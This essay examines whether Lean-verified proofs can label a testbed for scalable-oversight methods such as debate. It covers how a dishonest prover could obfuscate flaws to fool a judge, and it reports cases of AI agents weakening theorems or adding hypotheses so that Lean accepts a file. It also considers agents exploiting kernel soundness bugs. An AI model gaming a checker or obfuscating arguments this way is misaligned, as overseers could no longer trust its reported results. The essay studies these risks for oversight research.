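*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reintroduces recursion and makes the opponent's task easier. A prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and an estimator gives the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim where it thinks the estimator is wrong and states whether the probability is too high or too low. That subclaim becomes the next topic, and the last one goes to the judge. The prover earns a starting reward for agreeing with the estimator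 on the original claim, and after that earns reward only by correctly predicting the estimator's errors.

The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither model can tell which. The estimator gives each a 10% chance of being false. The prover will most likely pick a true one, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw the same way in the next round, the estimate is off by about one point, so the prover gains very little from obfuscation.

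The main theorem has two parts, soundness and completeness. Soundness means that an estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's can, on average, keep a dishonest prover from profiting. Completeness means that an honest prover can win against any estimator, under two assumptions called provability and stability. Provability requires the prover to know the right answer to every subclaim. Stability limits how much errors in the subclaims can affect the main claim. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the main claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε.

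If two-thirds of published studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies do has ρ = 4, because overturning it would require discrediting a quarter of the favorable studies. But if a claim needs all of its q subclaims, one error in a random position is enough to make it fail. Each subclaim is then wrong with probability 1/q while the claim fails every time, so ρ = q. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows as ρ to the power of d, where d is the number of rounds. A 512-step proof cut in half nine times has ρ = 2 at each level, so it needs on the order of 2⁹ = 512 debates, which is no real saving over checking every step.

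In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) simplify the protocol and strengthen its guarantee, which now holds for each question and not only on average. The opponent either picks a subclaim to pursue or shows that the prover's breakdown is too sensitive to errors, in which case the prover loses. For example, a prover who relies on 50 supportive papers out of 99 loses, even if all 50 are sound, because one bad paper would overturn the majority. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats the judge as a black box, with access to its answers but not to how it reaches them. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) removes the second debater, but according to Li and colleagues, its method also needs either robustness to errors or a special algebraic structure in the judge's answers.

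Unlike most fields, mathematics has explicit rules for deciding whether a step follows, so a formal proof isn't subject to that limit. This is a strong reason to use the testbed, because Lean can provide an answer key for the long, fragile arguments on which the theorems predict debate will struggle.

### What long proofs could test

The theorems lead to predictions about the two error rates. If doubly-efficient debate works as described, false acceptances should stay rare as proofs get longer. Under prover-estimator debate, the errors should appear as false rejections, because the protocol rejects unstable arguments even when they are correct. Reporting only accuracy would not distinguish false acceptances from false rejections.

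Planted flaws could test whether debaters can find errors. The experimenter can plant a flaw without telling the debaters where it is, then ask them which half of the proof contains it. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a 2025 post by Brown-Cohen and Irving, Beth Barnes hopes for a protocol that can distinguish arguments in which the debaters would know where to look for a flaw from those in which they wouldn't. Plotting scores on this task against proof length would show how often each case arises. Irving adds that the theory needs debaters of similar ability, because a much stronger prover could hide things from its opponent. The experimenter could test this by pairing debaters of unequal strength.

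However, a flaw inserted into a sound proof may be easier to spot than one a debater has learned to hide. A fair test of obfuscation would also need proofs from models trained to mislead, with the flaws located afterward.

Stability could depend on whether the experimenter's labels mark the truth of a theorem or the correctness of a particular argument for it. Brown-Cohen and Irving report that stable arguments exist whenever enough independent evidence supports a claim. A theorem can have such evidence, such as several unrelated proofs, but this evidence doesn't help show that a particular argument is correct, because that depends on every step. A debate method might therefore do well against theorem labels but badly against argument labels on the same set of proofs.

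Several researchers have asked for something close to this testbed. UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation* requests a dataset of debate questions on which a dishonest system could succeed through obfuscation, though it doesn't mention formal proofs. Irving wants such datasets because he thinks later oversight experiments have been too underpowered to detect the problem. Barnes would prefer to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each case, and to test whether they reach the right answer very reliably rather than whether they beat a baseline. Formal labels would reduce the cost of the answer key for either kind of study, but not the cost of skilled judges' time. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention Lean for a different purpose, suggesting that debaters could supply Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and debate only the fuzzier ones.

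Others have built parts of the design. *FaithSieve* has step labels for 350 olympiad problems and 200 university-level ones, but it reverses the roles, with human experts verifying the answer key and Lean assisting the system under test. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) has a weaker model judge a stronger one on mathematics that a program can mark. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) offers a general framework for comparing oversight methods, and *synthetic scalable oversight* replaces real arguments with simulated ones. Non-exhaustive searches in early December 2026 found no study that runs the whole design and no paper that proposes it. The main missing piece appears to be a large collection of long written proofs, both sound and flawed, with labels derived from Lean for each argument and step.

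## The case that only the theorem statement still needs a judge

Building that collection would take a lot of work, and one argument implies that the work would be wasted. If Lean can check every proof in the collection, nobody needs a judge for any of them. Brando Miranda, a computer scientist at Stanford, made this argument in two blog posts in April and June 2026. The argument is a problem for the testbed because it starts from the testbed's own assumption that Lean checks proofs more reliably than a judge does.

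### Miranda's argument

The April post begins with a worry from Miranda's lab that AI models write faster than anyone can read, so researchers skim the text, trust it and move on. One colleague had met students who were sure they had found something but could neither explain it nor catch its errors. Miranda (2026) replies in *Asking the Right Question* that this worry comes from treating checking as a single activity, when in mathematics it has two very unequal parts. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is hundreds of pages long, but the theorem fits on one line. If the kernel checks the proof, a person only has to confirm that the Lean statement expresses the theorem.

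In June, *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (Miranda, 2026) used this point to criticize benchmarks that test how well AI models grade written proofs. The argument has four steps.

1. People turn to an AI judge because no human can audit a long argument line by line. In mathematics, that problem is solved once the argument is formal.
2. Only the statement needs a faithful translation. Given the right formal statement, an agent can look for a proof, which is the easier part.
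3. The kernel then checks all of the difficult reasoning. Several AI judges can agree with each other and be wrong, whereas the kernel's verdict doesn't depend on any model's training.
4. The judge has one job left, which is to decide whether the formal theorem is the one that people meant.

Miranda's example of misplaced effort is QEDBench, which took more than 1,000 hours of PhD-level grading to measure how reliably models grade university-level proofs. He doesn't object to the method, but he says it tests models on a task Lean does automatically. He would prefer more work like VeriBench, which tests whether agents can write formal theorems that cover everything they should.

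Running the kernel is free, but producing a formal proof for it to check is not, as the cost of Theo's formalizations shows. The second step is also much safer for competition problems than for research papers, since Theo needed extra axioms to finish most of the papers. Still, the test of AIProver supports Miranda's view of where the difficulty lies, because when the best agents failed, it was mostly by proving the wrong theorem.

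The argument creates a problem for the testbed. Judges are needed only for proofs that nobody has formalized, and the testbed can't include those because they have no formal label. The experiment would therefore measure how well judges perform a task that exists only because the experimenter is hiding the answer. As formalization gets easier, fewer people would have any other reason to care about that task.

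But sandwiching studies also hide the answer from the judge. The experts already know whether each solution is right, so nobody needs the assisted judge's ruling. The experimenter wants to learn whether debate or critique helps, so that people can use it on work that has no answer key. The dilemma is therefore serious only if the results don't carry over to such work, or if Lean can eventually check all of it. Miranda leans toward the second possibility. In what he calls a "hot take", he suggests that most of what people care about, including love, could be expressed mathematically, which would reduce many oversight problems to asking the right question. People would then have little left to supervise with debate and critique, but if he is wrong, they will still need these methods and somewhere to test them.

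Miranda concedes some limits. Some true statements have no proof, as Gödel showed. The person checking a formal statement also has to understand it, including its definitions and assumptions, and can skim it as carelessly as any other text.

### Four questions about a Lean file

The third step assumes that "Lean accepted it" settles the matter. Kevin Buzzard addressed that assumption in November 2026, after hearing two opposite reactions to AI-generated Lean code. Some people thought any paper with Lean code must be correct. Others thought the code meant very little, because Lean had recently had a serious bug and AI systems look for shortcuts. In his post on Xena, Buzzard rejects both views and gives four questions to ask before believing such a claim.

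The first question is whether the Lean statement matches the written one, and someone has to read the code to find out. Here is a slight variation on Buzzard's example.

```lean
def FermatsLastTheorem : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : Nat, 2 < n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

The statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, but it is false because `Nat` includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it, because defining a statement doesn't assert that it is true. People would discover this error when every attempt at a proof failed. Other mismatches remain in finished formalizations. Buzzard counts about 38 formalizations in OpenAI's October release that don't state the main theorem of the paper they accompany.

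The second question is whether the code compiles. Buzzard runs unfamiliar code in a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer, because AI-generated code could in theory delete files.

The third question is whether the code proves the theorem as stated. Code can state the right theorem but hide a `sorry`, an extra axiom or an altered definition, which the comparator tool is designed to rule out. According to Lean's *Comparator*, the tool's guarantee holds only if the user controls the trusted file and everything it imports, hasn't already compiled the submitted code on the same machine, and has a working sandbox and a correct kernel.

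Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* quotes the fourth question as "does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?" The user answers it by running the proof through other kernels.

Programs can answer every question except the first, which Miranda leaves to a judge. The only exception is for problems that ask for an object, such as a number or a formula, as well as a proof that it is correct. If the problem is to find 17 × 23, a solver could answer "17 × 23" and correctly prove that the answer equals 17 × 23. Comparator's documentation therefore requires an additional check of such answers, possibly by a person. In these cases the judge has to read part of the solution as well as the question.

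### Bugs in the kernel

A soundness bug lets a proof assistant accept a proof of something false. One such bug could undermine every result, because any statement follows from a contradiction.

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance and containing no `sorry`. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, a separate checker written by Chris Bailey. But the disproof was invalid because it exploited a programming mistake in the kernel (de Moura, 2026, *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*). Kiran Gopinathan isolated the problem and reported it on July 28, and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later.

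Nanoda accepted the invalid disproof because of a different bug. The version used was about a week old, and a fix was already available. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI soon found more bugs in the kernel using an AI system specialized in cybersecurity. Lean (2026) lists additional soundness fixes in its release notes of August 21, some of them for bugs that Selsam found with OpenAI's internal models. Nanoda caught several of the resulting false proofs but accepted at least one. According to the notes for another Lean release, some of the bugs also affected proofs checked with comparator, unless the user had added an external checker.

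In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026), who created the proof assistant Isabelle, questions whether external checkers are worth having. He knew of no case in which one had caught a soundness error that the main kernel had missed. He compares using them to towing a spare car everywhere in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare doesn't start. Two days after he published this on July 30, de Moura reported that the external checker nanoda had caught all the further mistakes Selsam had found by then. People had gone looking for those mistakes, so Paulson may still be right that no external checker has ever caught an error in a proof someone was relying on, but a second checker clearly can stop a false proof that the first one accepts.

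Such a bug would probably almost never give an experimenter a wrong label by accident. The bugs in de Moura's postmortem can be reached only by code that bypasses Lean's usual processing and hands material directly to the kernel, so an agent would have to exploit one deliberately. In a December post, *Riemann con leche*, Joachim Breitner (2026), who works on Lean's checkers, calls this concern theoretical because he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to. The apparent exceptions were publicity stunts.

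That is one developer's experience over a few months, and agents under heavier pressure might behave differently. But an agent can get a file accepted much more easily by adding a hypothesis or weakening the theorem than by breaking the kernel, and even a perfect kernel wouldn't prevent that kind of cheating. Claude and Codex both did this when Tekriwal and colleagues used them to formalize numerical methods.

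### Checkers that come with proofs

Lean's developers responded to the bugs by adding more kernels. In October 2026, de Moura announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean includes four kernels besides the official one, and that a single new command runs a proof through all of them. The command also works on an exported copy of the proof, inside a sandbox.

Two of the four address the risk that, even with many checkers, all of them contain bugs. Con-leche is the first Lean kernel with a proof of its own consistency. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a body of Lean code, all of that code can be interpreted in set theory. A contradiction can't be interpreted this way, so con-leche can never accept a proof of one. This excludes mistakes in the program and also answers people who suspected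 a flaw in the rules of Lean's logic.

The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof. This is somewhat circular, although a kernel bug would do harm only if it affected that particular proof. Another risk is that the compiler introduces an error when it turns con-leche's code into an executable program. To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same method. A compiler error would then go unnoticed only if it occurred in both languages.

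The proof also assumes that the set theory it uses is consistent. Logicians already knew that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if standard set theory remains consistent with infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals" added, which are infinite sizes so large that the standard axioms can't prove they exist. Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, shows that Lean and this enlarged set theory also prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a statement of this kind, so if the software works, trusting a Lean proof of it requires no more than trusting that theory.

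These checks are fast for now. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. But de Moura warns that the current approach won't scale to the libraries of a billion lines or more that some people are proposing.

### The Riemann hypothesis in a day

The new checkers were soon needed for a much more important proof, that of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis states that the zeta function equals zero only at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and at points with real part ½. On November 20, 2026, Alpöge released his proof, which he had found with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files.

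No paper came with them, because Alpöge thought it would be inappropriate to publish a huge, unreadable document. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) recounts that he first gave its length as more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000. No team of referees could have worked through a document of either length. Nevertheless, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), a joint statement that follows Buzzard's four questions, certified the proof as correct the next day.

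Checking that the statement was right was unusually easy, because the Riemann hypothesis was already stated in Mathlib, where experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. pengowray points out in *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that two short files contain everything Alpöge's release claims to prove, and the other 175,185 files support it. The two files also cover four related statements, including the generalized hypothesis for a larger family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions. The release defines those four itself, so Mathlib's review doesn't cover them. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, explains why all five theorems mean what they should in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

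Compiling the code took a lot of computing power but no mathematical judgment. Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all the files had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. By the time of the joint statement, dozens of people had also compiled them without errors and obtained identical exported copies of the proof.

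To check whether the code proved the right theorem, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Comparator and a second, independently written tool both found that Alpöge's theorem matched that statement exactly. The theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.

Finally, several kernels checked the exported proof. The export is inert data, so malicious code hidden in the original files couldn't have interfered. Nanoda took less than 28 minutes on Andrew Sutherland's machine at MIT. In Rubinstein's run, it checked the 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the five results depend on. Con-leche and con-ron also accepted the proof.

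Claude was involved in almost every stage. It worked on the proof and wrote con-leche, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein used Claude Code to run their checks. This would be a serious problem if the verdict rested on Claude's opinion of the argument. But other people wrote nanoda and the official kernel, and anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the checks, which gives more assurance than an AI judge related to the prover could.

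This is the best case for Miranda's position. Nobody had to follow the argument to know that the theorem was true. People only had to judge one short statement, and for the Riemann hypothesis itself, experts had done that before the proof existed.

### A proof with no readable argument

Alpöge suspected that much of the code was unnecessary. Five days later, on November 25, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, confirmed this by posting a Lean proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines. They also posted a more readable edition of about 300,000 lines. Rubinstein checked the shorter edition with comparator in its strictest mode, and after five hours all six kernels had accepted it. Sutherland's runs had the same result.

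The short edition is less than half a percent of the length of the original, but at 40 lines per page it would still fill 1,900 pages. It is also code, which people find hard to learn from. Rubinstein has therefore started writing the argument in ordinary mathematical prose, with help from Claude, Codex and Gemini. A first draft of 164 pages appeared on November 21, the day after Alpöge's announcement, and a second draft of 265 pages followed a day later.

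The second draft derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, together with two estimates that it proves from published theorems. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen numbered hypotheses in the language of classical number theory, none of which it proves outright, and identifies what it takes from the Lean code. Rubinstein describes the draft as a work in progress and lists what remains to be written.

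Usually a written proof exists first and the difficulty is getting it into Lean, but here the formal proof came first and the written one is missing. A judge who received only Rubinstein's 265 pages would have to rule, correctly, that they don't prove the theorem, even though the theorem is true and six kernels have accepted a proof of it. If the judge were scored on whether the theorem is true, that ruling would be marked as a mistake.

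### Arguments that never reach Lean

Miranda's prediction that people will soon stop needing judges for written proofs depends on how much mathematics gets formalized. Hales describes very rapid progress. When the company Math Inc. formalized the prime number theorem with AI in September 2025, people still had to step in whenever the system got stuck. By May 2026, a group at Meta had automatically formalized a large part of 26 mathematics textbooks. In September, Jared Lichtman announced a project to translate all known mathematics into formal code.

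Even so, most written arguments never become formal proofs. More than half of the papers in OpenAI's October release came without any Lean code, although the company had every reason to show its results were correct. Some theorems can't be stated in Lean until someone has written thousands of lines of definitions. And much of mathematics happens before there is a finished proof to translate. Someone choosing among three possible approaches to a problem needs an opinion on each today and can't wait for an agent to formalize all three. A wrong opinion may waste weeks of work, but no formal proof will ever show that it was wrong.

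Falling costs will weaken this reply, at least for finished papers. They will do much less for people who want to know why a theorem is true. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, writes that he believes results verified in Lean but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He borrows an example from David Bessis. A straight line can't cross a circle at more than two points, and the way to become convinced is to try to picture a line that crosses at three. People who try and fail learn something about lines and circles that they wouldn't learn from a certificate.

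Friedman also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who won't believe a claim until compelled to. Lean automates the skeptic's role. A mathematician who leaves that role entirely to Lean learns that the claim held up, but not what the objections were or how they were answered. Debate and critique, by contrast, present the objections to a person.

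Miranda could accept all of this and still hold that correctness no longer needs a judge, since Friedman is describing what mathematicians want from a proof beyond certainty. But people who want reasons will keep writing explanations, or asking AI systems to write them, and an explanation of a true theorem can be wrong. The certificate for the Riemann hypothesis covers the Lean code but not Rubinstein's draft. If someone finishes that draft, readers will again have only an afternoon to decide whether to believe a few hundred pages of prose.

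## The case that a checked proof does not vouch for the written one

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that Lean's acceptance of a theorem may give no support to a written proof of it, because an AI system can change the argument while translating it. DeMillo and Lipton go further and deny that a machine-checked proof is a proof if nobody can read it. The second argument is partly about the purpose of mathematics, but the first is about evidence, and an experimenter who wants formal labels has to answer it.

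### A wrong proof in, a correct proof out

One example from Bastounis and colleagues is the theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The written proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and concludes that it can't be negative because neither factor is. Both steps are wrong. At x = 0 the polynomial equals 1 but the factorization gives −1, and x − 1 is negative for every x below 1. The theorem is still true, because the correct factorization is (x + 1)(x − 1)².

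Bastounis and colleagues show a real chat in which a user gives the wrong proof to ChatGPT, running GPT-6 Astra Ultra, and asks for the same argument as Lean code that compiles. The chatbot worked out the correct roots and used them in a valid Lean proof. An answer key that recorded only Lean's acceptance would wrongly mark the user's proof correct, as it would for the hypothetical student who wrote both even numbers as 2k.

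In another chat, the written proof was correct and the model replaced it anyway. The theorem is that, for a real symmetric matrix A, the sum of the diagonal entries of A² is never negative. The written proof switches to coordinates in which A is diagonal, where the sum becomes a sum of squared eigenvalues. The Lean proof keeps the original coordinates and uses the symmetry of A to write the same quantity as the sum of the squares of all its entries. An experimenter who labeled the written proof sound on the basis of the Lean proof would be right only by luck, since Lean never checked the change of coordinates.

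The paper gives one chat for each example and doesn't report the number of trials, so it shows that such substitutions happen but not how often. The request in the first example also made a faithful answer impossible, because a false factorization can't compile as a finished proof. A model told to translate the argument as written, and to leave a `sorry` wherever a step fails, might behave differently. Codex restored the full statement of Taylor's theorem after Tekriwal and colleagues reminded it of a similar instruction.

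Many systems work under a request like the one in the chats. Bastounis and colleagues describe a loop in which the system uses the written proof as a guide and revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it. Stopping doesn't depend on whether the Lean proof follows the written one. If the written proof is wrong, the system can finish only by finding a different proof.

The experiment needs labels for whether each written argument proves its theorem. Lean's acceptance of a formal proof supports only the label "the theorem is true", provided that the formal statement is right.

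Translating the Lean proof back into prose and comparing it with the original written proof doesn't avoid the problem, because someone still has to decide whether the new prose matches the Lean code and whether its reasoning matches the original.

### Two mismatches in the Navier–Stokes proof

The most prominent case in the paper is OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids with viscosity. *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* proves that, for every positive viscosity, a smooth external force can make the velocity of a fluid initially at rest grow without bound in finite time while its kinetic energy stays bounded. The official statement of the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem lists four alternatives, and proving any one resolves it. OpenAI's theorem is alternative C, for a fluid in all of space, and a corollary gives alternative D, for periodic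 flows.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that agents running an unreleased model found the proof in about 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalize and verify it in Lean. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* called the Lean version the part that matters most, since anyone can check it without trusting the company's mathematics. This is true for the theorem, but in the written proof, which runs to about 165 pages, Bastounis and colleagues found two places where the closest Lean result differs from the written one.

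| Intermediate result | Written proof | Lean proof |
|---|---|---|
| Undoing a derivative (Lemma 8.6) | Bounds m derivatives of the output using m + 4 derivatives of the input | Uses m + 5 derivatives of the input |
| Effect of pressure near a large sphere (equation 10.19) | (C/R) × [(B + 1)√B + B^(3/4)/R^(3/4)] | C × [(√B + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + B^(3/4)/R^(7/4)] |

The lemma in the first row concerns a smooth function on a two-dimensional torus, which can be written as a sum of waves. If the function has m + 4 bounded derivatives, the wave with frequency k shrinks at least as fast as 1/|k|^(m+4). Undoing the derivative multiplies that wave by at most about |k|, and taking m derivatives multiplies it by |k|^m, which leaves 1/|k|³. The sum of these terms is finite in two dimensions, so the written bound is correct and takes only a few lines to check. The Lean proof uses a more general lemma that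 leaves 1/|k|⁴ and requires one more derivative. Its bound is weaker, but the function has derivatives of every order, and the later steps appear to need only some fixed number of extra ones.

The mismatch in the second row is larger because the two proofs use different methods. The bound helps show that two solutions with the same force and starting state are identical. A measures how steeply the difference between the solutions varies inside a ball of radius R, B measures the size of the difference, and C doesn't depend on R. The written proof cites a standard theorem about operators called Riesz transforms. The Lean proof avoids that theorem, but its method brings A into the bound. However, the Lean bound holds at every time, while the written one holds only at almost every time.

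Bastounis and colleagues find the two pressure bounds hard to compare, but either is enough for the proof. OpenAI also proves that B is at most a constant times A + 1/R. Substituting this into either bound gives terms in which A appears to the power 3/2 or less, each divided by at least R. The rest of the argument has an A² term that can absorb them, and what remains vanishes as R grows. So neither mismatch puts the theorem in doubt. Bastounis and colleagues accept that Lean shows the theorem is correct, and they do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

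The mismatches do affect how far readers can trust the written proofs. A mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 in a setting where only four extra derivatives are available has to check the written proof. OpenAI's code repository, *NavierStokesAndEuler*, describes the code as a formalization of the paper's "results". That doesn't imply that the code follows the paper's proofs, but many readers will assume it does.

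Two mismatches can't give an error rate either, since the researchers didn't choose the passages at random. For each mismatch, they show a chat in which GPT-6 Astra Ultra identified the discrepancy in a little over three minutes, but the prompt had named the passage and said they suspected a mistranslation. They also compared the prose with the code by hand, which they found delicate and very time-consuming. Based on a preliminary look, they predict substantial mistranslations in OpenAI's companion proof about the Euler equations.

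People who release a proof can make it much easier to compare the written version with the checked one. *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), a paper written largely by AI agents, comes with a list that matches its numbered statements and proof steps to Lean code. The list also records differences in form, such as an explicit constant where the text gives only an order of magnitude. A similar list for the Navier–Stokes paper could have included the fifth derivative. Someone independent would still have to check the list for *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions*, because agents produced both the text and the code, and the human author reports checking only the main Lean definitions and statements.

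### A limit on every translator

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that better models can't remove the problem completely. Suppose a textbook defines n as the smallest natural number for which an equation involving n has no solution in natural numbers. It then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but r is undefined if the equation has a solution for every n. For example, the equation x + y = n always has the solution x = n, y = 0.

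Lean can still accept a translation of this passage, because Mathlib's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. The code then sets n = 0 and r = 1 without warning.

The researchers prove that no program can decide, for every polynomial equation with nine or more unknowns besides n, whether such an n exists. This holds even if the program can use a device that solves the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. More elaborate definitions make the task harder without limit, and the researchers conclude that faithful autoformalization is "harder than any computational problem".

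That conclusion applies to a translator that must always either translate a text faithfully or correctly declare that no faithful translation exists. A translator that may give up can refuse to use n until Lean has a proof that n exists. It would then return no verdict on some sound texts, but that wouldn't put wrong labels in the answer key. A human referee wouldn't need to solve the halting problem either. The referee would ask the author to prove that n exists, because without that proof the argument has a gap even if n exists.

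The theorem also gives no estimate of how often translators fail on ordinary papers. That rate depends on the systems and the instructions they get, and several groups have begun to measure it.

### Who checks the definitions?

DeMillo and Lipton's objection dates from 1979, when they and Alan Perlis published *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* against the movement to formally verify computer programs. As *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) summarizes the argument, such verifications are long, mechanical and unreadable, so they never go through the process that makes people believe a theorem. DeMillo and Lipton now apply the argument to AI-generated mathematics under the headings of specification, regress and utility. Under each heading, they combine factual claims with views about what proofs are for, in different proportions.

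On specification, they ask who checks the definitions. Their example is Euler's formula V − E + F = 2, which relates the numbers of corners, edges and faces of a solid. Euler assumed that the solid had no holes or cavities. V − E + F is 0 for a picture frame and 4 for a cube with a hollow inside, and reaching a definition that excludes both took about a century of counterexamples. They expect AI systems to make similar mistakes in Lean definitions, and so to produce flawless proofs of the wrong theorem.

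There is good evidence that this happens. Meta's translation of 26 textbooks, which Hales lists as a milestone, contained 45,000 Lean declarations that the company described as verified. Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean community members who examined the files. Jack McCarthy looked at a book for which Meta reported success on 56% of the target statements and couldn't find one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent found that the system had apparently proved only results already in Mathlib in the algebraic geometry files. Meta had checked whether the translations were faithful, but mainly with other AI models.

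But these are failures of particular translators, and people found them by reading the statements. Readers can check the statement of a single theorem the same way before they trust it. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), agents wrote all the Lean code for a theorem about quantum computation. The research team and an author of the original paper then audited the main theorem and every definition it depends on. Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* gives a separate Lean version of the official alternatives, with notes on choices such as how to define a time derivative at the starting moment. Readers can compare this version with OpenAI's.

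DeMillo and Lipton also predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, because the definitions will never stop changing. The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem had already refuted this when their paper appeared.

Their history of Euler's formula supports a different claim, that mathematicians find good definitions by arguing about proofs. That would be true even if every translation were perfect. It is a good reason for people to keep reading proofs, but it doesn't cast doubt on a verdict about a theorem whose definitions are settled.

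### Who checks the checker?

The regress argument is almost entirely factual. DeMillo and Lipton list what someone who accepts a Lean proof has to trust, including the model's reasoning, the translation into code, the kernel, the compiler that built the kernel and the operating system. They draw on a 1984 lecture in which Ken Thompson showed that inspecting a program's code isn't enough to establish that the program can be trusted if the tools that build it are compromised.

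Some items on the list are wrong. Nobody has to trust the model's reasoning, because the kernel checks the result. The list also attributes nanoda's acceptance of the false Collatz disproof to blind spots it shared with the official kernel, but in his postmortem de Moura traced the error to a different bug. The other items are real risks, but they are shrinking now that Lean comes with several kernels.

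They also warn that the more results depend on a shared library, the more damage one false lemma in it could do. This risk is smaller for an experimenter's answer key, because nobody builds further mathematics on it.

*Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* describes a regress that adding more kernels doesn't shorten. A program can check that a formal statement expresses an informal question only if it has a formal version of the question. Somebody must then ask whether that version expresses the question, and so on, until a person simply judges that a formal object means an informal thing. The same is true of a written argument and its Lean translation. A formal label for an argument therefore always includes a judgment that Lean hasn't checked, and the experimenter has to show that this judgment is more reliable than the rulings it will be used to grade.

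*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) agrees with the 1979 paper that acceptance is social, but argues that the paper was wrong about where the social process would lead. By 2026 mathematicians trusted the kernel to check proofs and had moved on to asking whether the formal statement was the right one, which is the first of Buzzard's four questions. They had criticized the checker itself and come to accept it, much as the 1979 paper prescribed for theorems, and no longer needed to repeat this for every proof it accepted.

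### What use is a proof nobody reads?

In their argument about utility, DeMillo and Lipton assume for the sake of argument that the definitions and the software are perfect, and ask, "So what?" They see a proof as a message whose value lies in techniques that other people can use on new problems. Even a wrong proof can lead to new mathematics when someone refutes it. A machine-checked proof that nobody can read conveys only whether it was verified.

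This is mostly a claim about what proofs are for, and mathematicians disagree about that. Hales cares most about the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science and civilization, and a proof checker's verdict serves that purpose even if nobody enjoys reading the proof. The disagreement reflects two definitions of proof that Bayer and colleagues (2022) give. One is a formal derivation from axioms, which they considered too clumsy for any profound result, and the other is the argument mathematicians use in practice to convince an educated reader. AI systems have since made formal derivations practical for some profound results, but one as long as the derivation of Fermat's Last Theorem, at 13 million lines, still doesn't explain anything to a reader.

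*Why formalize mathematics?* argues that a computer can guarantee that a proof has no missing cases and that a definition changed to fix Lemma 12 hasn't broken Lemma 1, which leaves referees free to judge whether the ideas are new and important. But a referee can rely on that guarantee for a written paper only if the formal proof follows the paper. In the Navier–Stokes case, a person still has to check the two bounds that Bastounis and colleagues examined.

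Written proofs may get less scrutiny because the Lean version now sometimes comes first. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, observes that mathematicians have started using Lean as a time-stamp, to claim a theorem before writing a proof people can follow. Tristan Buckmaster even held back one result because its Lean verification hadn't finished. By the time the explanation appears, readers already believe the theorem and have less reason to look for mistakes in the text.

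A simple answer key needs only a verdict of right or wrong for each proof, as long as the verdict is about the argument the judge read. DeMillo and Lipton's complaint that the verdict explains nothing is therefore no objection to using it for grading. Bastounis and colleagues' complaint is more serious, because the machine may have checked a different argument from the one the judge read.

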